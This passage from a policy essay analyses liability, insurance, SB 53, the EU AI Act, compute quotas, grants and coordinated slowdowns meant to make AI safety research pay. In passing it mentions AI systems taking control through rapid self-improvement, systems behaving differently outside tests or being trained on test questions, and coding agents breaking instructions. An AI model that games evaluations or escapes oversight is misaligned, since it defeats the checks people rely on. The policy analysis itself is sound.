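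Testing can replace customers' judgement for failures that are fairly common. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, a buyer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. The buyer would need about three million such tests to be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million uses. Even then, the buyer would learn little if the system behaved differently outside the tests, or if its developer had trained it on the test questions.

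Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may also lobby for a specification that fits their own products and excludes their rivals'. An AI lab could press for a test that its model already passes, and a buyer without its own expertise would struggle to object.

Grants pay for effort, so the funder does not have to specify a finished product. This makes them better suited to problems whose solutions nobody yet knows how to test, such as how to measure the danger from AI. If grant-funded researchers developed a reliable test, a government could then promise to buy whatever passed it.

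## Which policies could redirect AI investment and what is in force

By December 2026, laws in California and the European Union required large AI companies to assess and report serious risks. Neither law set a minimum for safety spending, and most of the stronger measures were still proposals.

| Policy | Law | Voluntary promises | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Ordinary liability law | | Compulsory insurance against catastrophes |
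| Standards and audits | Californian and EU rules on frontier models | The White House Accord | Federal power to block dangerous models |
| Required shares of resources | | | Minimums for safety, limits on capabilities research |
| Funding | Government grants | Company and charitable grants | A promise to buy safety tools |
| Slowing down together | | Anthropic's own training delay | Speed limits on automated research |

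### Liability and insurance

Liability makes safety research more profitable by making accidents more expensive for the company that causes them. People harmed by an AI system can already sue for negligence, but they have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. A revised EU directive, due to apply to new products from December 9, 2026, extends product liability to software, including AI. It requires injured people to prove a defect but not carelessness.

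Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the lab can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. A safety project that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage a year, but the lab would turn it down because it would save only $500 million a year. Fines have the same limit, although they raise safety investment in Tsoy's model of everyday accidents.

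Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers have their own reasons to check how careful a company is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurance normally makes companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can more than offset this by charging riskier companies more, inspecting companies, refusing to cover bad practices or funding safety research. But insurers have also failed to reduce harm, by underpricing risks to win customers or by encouraging companies to tick boxes and hide information.

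According to Trout, insurers have the most room to improve safety where a rare catastrophe would hurt people who are not customers, whereas customers already press companies to prevent smaller product accidents. Frontier AI has several problems that insurers might correct: labs race for market share, safety research has large upfront costs and rivals can copy the results, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. One lab's disaster could also ruin every other lab's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident ruined the nuclear power industry's.

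But Trout does not expect the insurance market to solve these problems unaided, and proposes a law that would make a few large developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. The law would bar a lab from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A single insurer would not have to undercut rivals, and it could fund research that made all of its members safer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could gain from such a law, though the company did not fund the research.

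Insurance cannot remove the limit on liability, because insurers can run out of money too. If the lab in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, victims could collect at most $1.1 trillion of their $10 trillion in losses. For labs this valuable, inspections and risk-based premiums would matter more than the extra compensation. They would work only if the insurer could tell a safe lab from a dangerous one before a catastrophe.

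### Standards and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

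SB 53 lets each company choose its own level of safety. A company can be fined for breaking its promises but not for promising little, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so public embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive to comply.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue,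 or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3 percent of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

With a penalty that large, a safety project that keeps a model on sale in Europe can pay for itself. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so they are a less certain check on a model that a lab uses only for its own research. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models.

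Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to do more than these laws require when they signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the companies would also meet regularly to set standards. The Accord mentions possible future laws but creates no legal requirement.

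The Accord's wording leaves companies a lot of room. According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), the auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Controls intended to catch only the most obvious failures can pass such an audit and still miss subtle ones. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

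The federal government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy organisations objected that the framework was confidential. A confidential review may help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but it can't help a hospital or a bank choose the safer of two products, so it does little to make safety more profitable.

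State laws may not last, which weakens their effect on long research projects. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order aimed at the costs of complying with differing state laws. According to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, a proposed federal framework would give federal standards precedence over state AI laws. Congress had not enacted it by July.

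Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, which it would have to obey itself. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the US government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties that depend on worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. Independent evaluators would publish reviews of each developer's tests. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the replacement federal law is at least as strong as this proposal.

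### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A safety standard can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer acts first. Both companies can make the system safer, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

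Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which two companies split equally, and adding *a* units of safety costs a company *a*². Without any rule, each company adds 1 unit, because beyond that, adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
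| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Finished product must reach 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.1, finished product 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In this example, the product reaches a safety level of 2 without a rule, and requiring any level between 1.5 and 2 makes it less safe. If the rule requires 1.6, the developer knows that the specialist must get the product to 1.6 whatever happens, so the developer can stop paying for safety and leave all the work to the specialist.

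A stricter rule on the finished product raises safety but leaves the specialist with almost no profit. Rules for both companies raise safety and increase both companies' profits, because each gains from the other's extra safety work but neither would do its part alone.

Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule can backfire whenever, without it, the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. Whether it does also depends on how the specialist responds to the developer. In the example, an unregulated specialist adds 1 unit of safety to whatever the developer provides, so the final product is less safe when the developer provides less. The clients in Tsoy's model instead aim for a fixed level of safety and make up any shortfall, so weak rules don't backfire.

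SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers, so they avoid the mistake in the second row. The result is more of a warning about rules that cover only particular uses of AI, such as diagnosis or hiring. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they don't, neither company has a reason to add safety without a rule, so even a weak standard can only help.

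### Requiring a minimum share for safety

Requiring a minimum share of AI research budgets to go to safety would link safety spending directly to capabilities spending. In 2023, Bengio and other leading researchers called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Under such a rule, a lab that put another $2 billion into capabilities would also have to put $1 billion into safety, however large its expected profits.

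Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6 percent of its research compute isn't comparable to the third that researchers have called for. Their figure covers whole budgets and includes ethical use, while Anthropic's covers only compute and excludes work that also improves capabilities. A lab could get much closer to a third by counting its instruction-following research as safety. Because a quota would measure spending instead of results, a lab would also have reason to meet it with the safety work that helps its products most.

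A minimum share of compute for safety alone would also let labs put the rest into racing, which cancels part of the benefit in Gan's model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests two minimums, for example 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including capabilities research.

Their proposal avoids defining safety research, because auditors would check only that the lab published the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A lab could still use that compute to invent a better training method, but it would have to share the method with its rivals. The exceptions would be difficult because research on how a model might help someone build a weapon is too dangerous to publish, and a lab could try to hide valuable capabilities work under the same exception.

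Lifland and colleagues would ideally replace quotas with a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster each month. A lab that stayed at that ceiling all year would run a total risk of about 11 percent. A ceiling would still give labs a better incentive than a quota, because a lab that made its models safer could develop new capabilities sooner. Its most profitable research would therefore depend on its safety research. But assessors would have to estimate a danger that nobody knows how to measure well, and a hostile or incompetent government could misuse their judgements.

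### Limiting capabilities research and checking the accounts

Dean and Larsen would limit capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In their example of a lab that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, serving customers takes 19 percent, and work for customers that also feeds into training takes 2 percent. When capabilities research is limited to about 20 percent, serving customers takes 51 percent, and safeguards and research with minimal capabilities effects get 11 percent each, up from 4 percent each.

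Most of the freed compute goes to customers because a limit on capabilities does not make safety research more profitable. It only rules out promising capabilities experiments, which were the most attractive alternative use of the chips. Safety teams must still compete with paying customers for compute, which can be hard at a lab that is short of it.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they would use the extra year to set up a more durable policy.

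Any such limit needs reliable accounts. Perhaps every two weeks, labs would publish figures and descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those they had classed as outside capabilities research. Projects using more compute would be more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would check the figures. If 10 percent of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. The auditor would also have to recognise that the project was mislabelled from its description.

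Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs this kind of disclosure, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, if a law banned labs from using a new model in their own research for three months, a lab could break the ban by running the model on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first add the disclosures to the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later move them to financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

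Classifying work as safety research remains the weakest point. Westover and Sheffield want a definition simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on, and suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to apply. That would make cheating harder, but safety research would then have to compete with capabilities research for the same limited compute, so a policy meant to slow capabilities could also reduce safety investment.

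### Paying for safety research

Grants can support work that neither customers nor labs want to pay for. The UK government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026, the project had £27 million, some of it from OpenAI. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy put $20 million into a programme for research on safe AI systems.

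Newer charitable programmes are also small. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for policy work, rather than technical research, on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers researchers in San Francisco and Berlin money, office space and compute. Compute may be the most useful of these for safety researchers outside the labs, because they compete for chips with companies that expect huge profits.

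The Alignment Project's £27 million is about a tenth of what Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026, according to the rough estimate from its accounts. Grants on this scale can't match the labs' own research, but they can pay people to look for problems that a lab would rather not find and to publish the results.

Prizes have been smaller still. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, paid $274,000 for ideas on how to uncover an AI system's knowledge. Its researchers had to judge proposals because nobody had a finished solution to test. The Center for AI Safety later offered $250,000 for new ways to measure safety. The US defence research agency DARPA could apply a stricter test in a contest that ended in 2025. It gave $4 million to the team whose AI system was best at finding and repairing flaws that the organisers had planted in software. However,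 that prize was for improving software security rather than for making AI systems easier for people to control.

No government appears to have promised to buy an AI safety tool that does not yet exist. A tool that detects when a coding agent breaks its instructions would be a reasonable place to start, because testers can plant violations as DARPA planted flaws. But such a promise might mostly reward work that businesses would soon have paid for anyway.

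### Reducing the reward for winning

A more direct way to weaken the pull of expected profit is to share it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a pledge by labs to give away part of any extremely large profits. The pledge leaves the winner with less and gives the losers something they value, such as funding for good causes. This reduces the contest prize in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to:

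new prize = e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Here e is the original prize, τ is the share of profits the winner gives away, and d is how much less a lab values a donated dollar than a dollar it keeps. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the prize is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the labs pledge half of the profits and value a donated dollar 40 percent less than one they keep, the prize falls to about 0.31 and the chance of disaster to 36 percent.

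Both labs gain even after the donation. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.35, because the profits are less likely to be lost. The gains are largest when the race is most dangerous. The pledge could be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no lab can leave the donating to others.

The main weakness of the pledge is that a lab rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay. Investors might also dislike the pledge, since they invest partly in the hope of extreme profits. OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn, which was the closest any frontier lab came to such a clause, but it dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025.

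### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined five principles for US legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The assessments, tests and evaluators would mainly provide assurance. Speed limits would change the return on safety more, because a lab that spent an extra month on testing would fall less far behind if its rivals' progress was also limited.

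Amodei calls this an early outline, and no legislature has adopted it. An international agreement is further off. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November 10, acknowledges that no country or company can manage all the risks alone. It expresses shared aims but does not limit the speed of AI development.

A common objection is that slowing American labs would help China. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would also slow Chinese labs, because they learn from American models and could steal American methods. This is plausible while Chinese labs are behind, but becomes less so as they catch up.

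Labs that slow down together without a law may face lawsuits. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

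Agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law because companies can use them to raise prices or avoid the cost of improving their products. A slowdown that moved compute to serving customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would increase the supply of today's AI services but delay better ones, so customers could gain or lose. A law that imposed the same limits should carry less antitrust risk for the companies than a private agreement, since they would be following a government requirement rather than coordinating with rivals.

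### Whether early rules would do more harm than good

Bryan and Teodoridis warn that governments know too little about a new technology to regulate it well. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A rule can also block the solution to the problem it addresses. For example, a limit on model size would make AI more dangerous if larger models turn out to be easier to understand and control.

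Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators for part of the lead light-water reactors gained in nuclear power. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of designs, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. Bryan and Teodoridis would therefore restrict AI in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms, and otherwise rely more on liability.

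However, liability is weakest against the largest harms. Bryan and Teodoridis cite a theoretical argument by Acemoglu and Lensman for more caution when harm is irreversible and likely to affect many industries at once. A government might then allow experiments with AI in less dangerous industries, but keep it out of nuclear power stations until those industries had shown that people could control it.

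The nuclear example is also a stronger argument against some rules than others. The Atomic Energy Commission chose between designs, whereas SB 53 and the EU's testing duties let a lab build any design but require it to look for dangers. The objection applies more to a limit on capabilities research, which would stop some experiments that might have made AI easier to control. Regular disclosure of how labs use compute would restrict no research, and it would give governments some of the information that Bryan and Teodoridis worry is missing.
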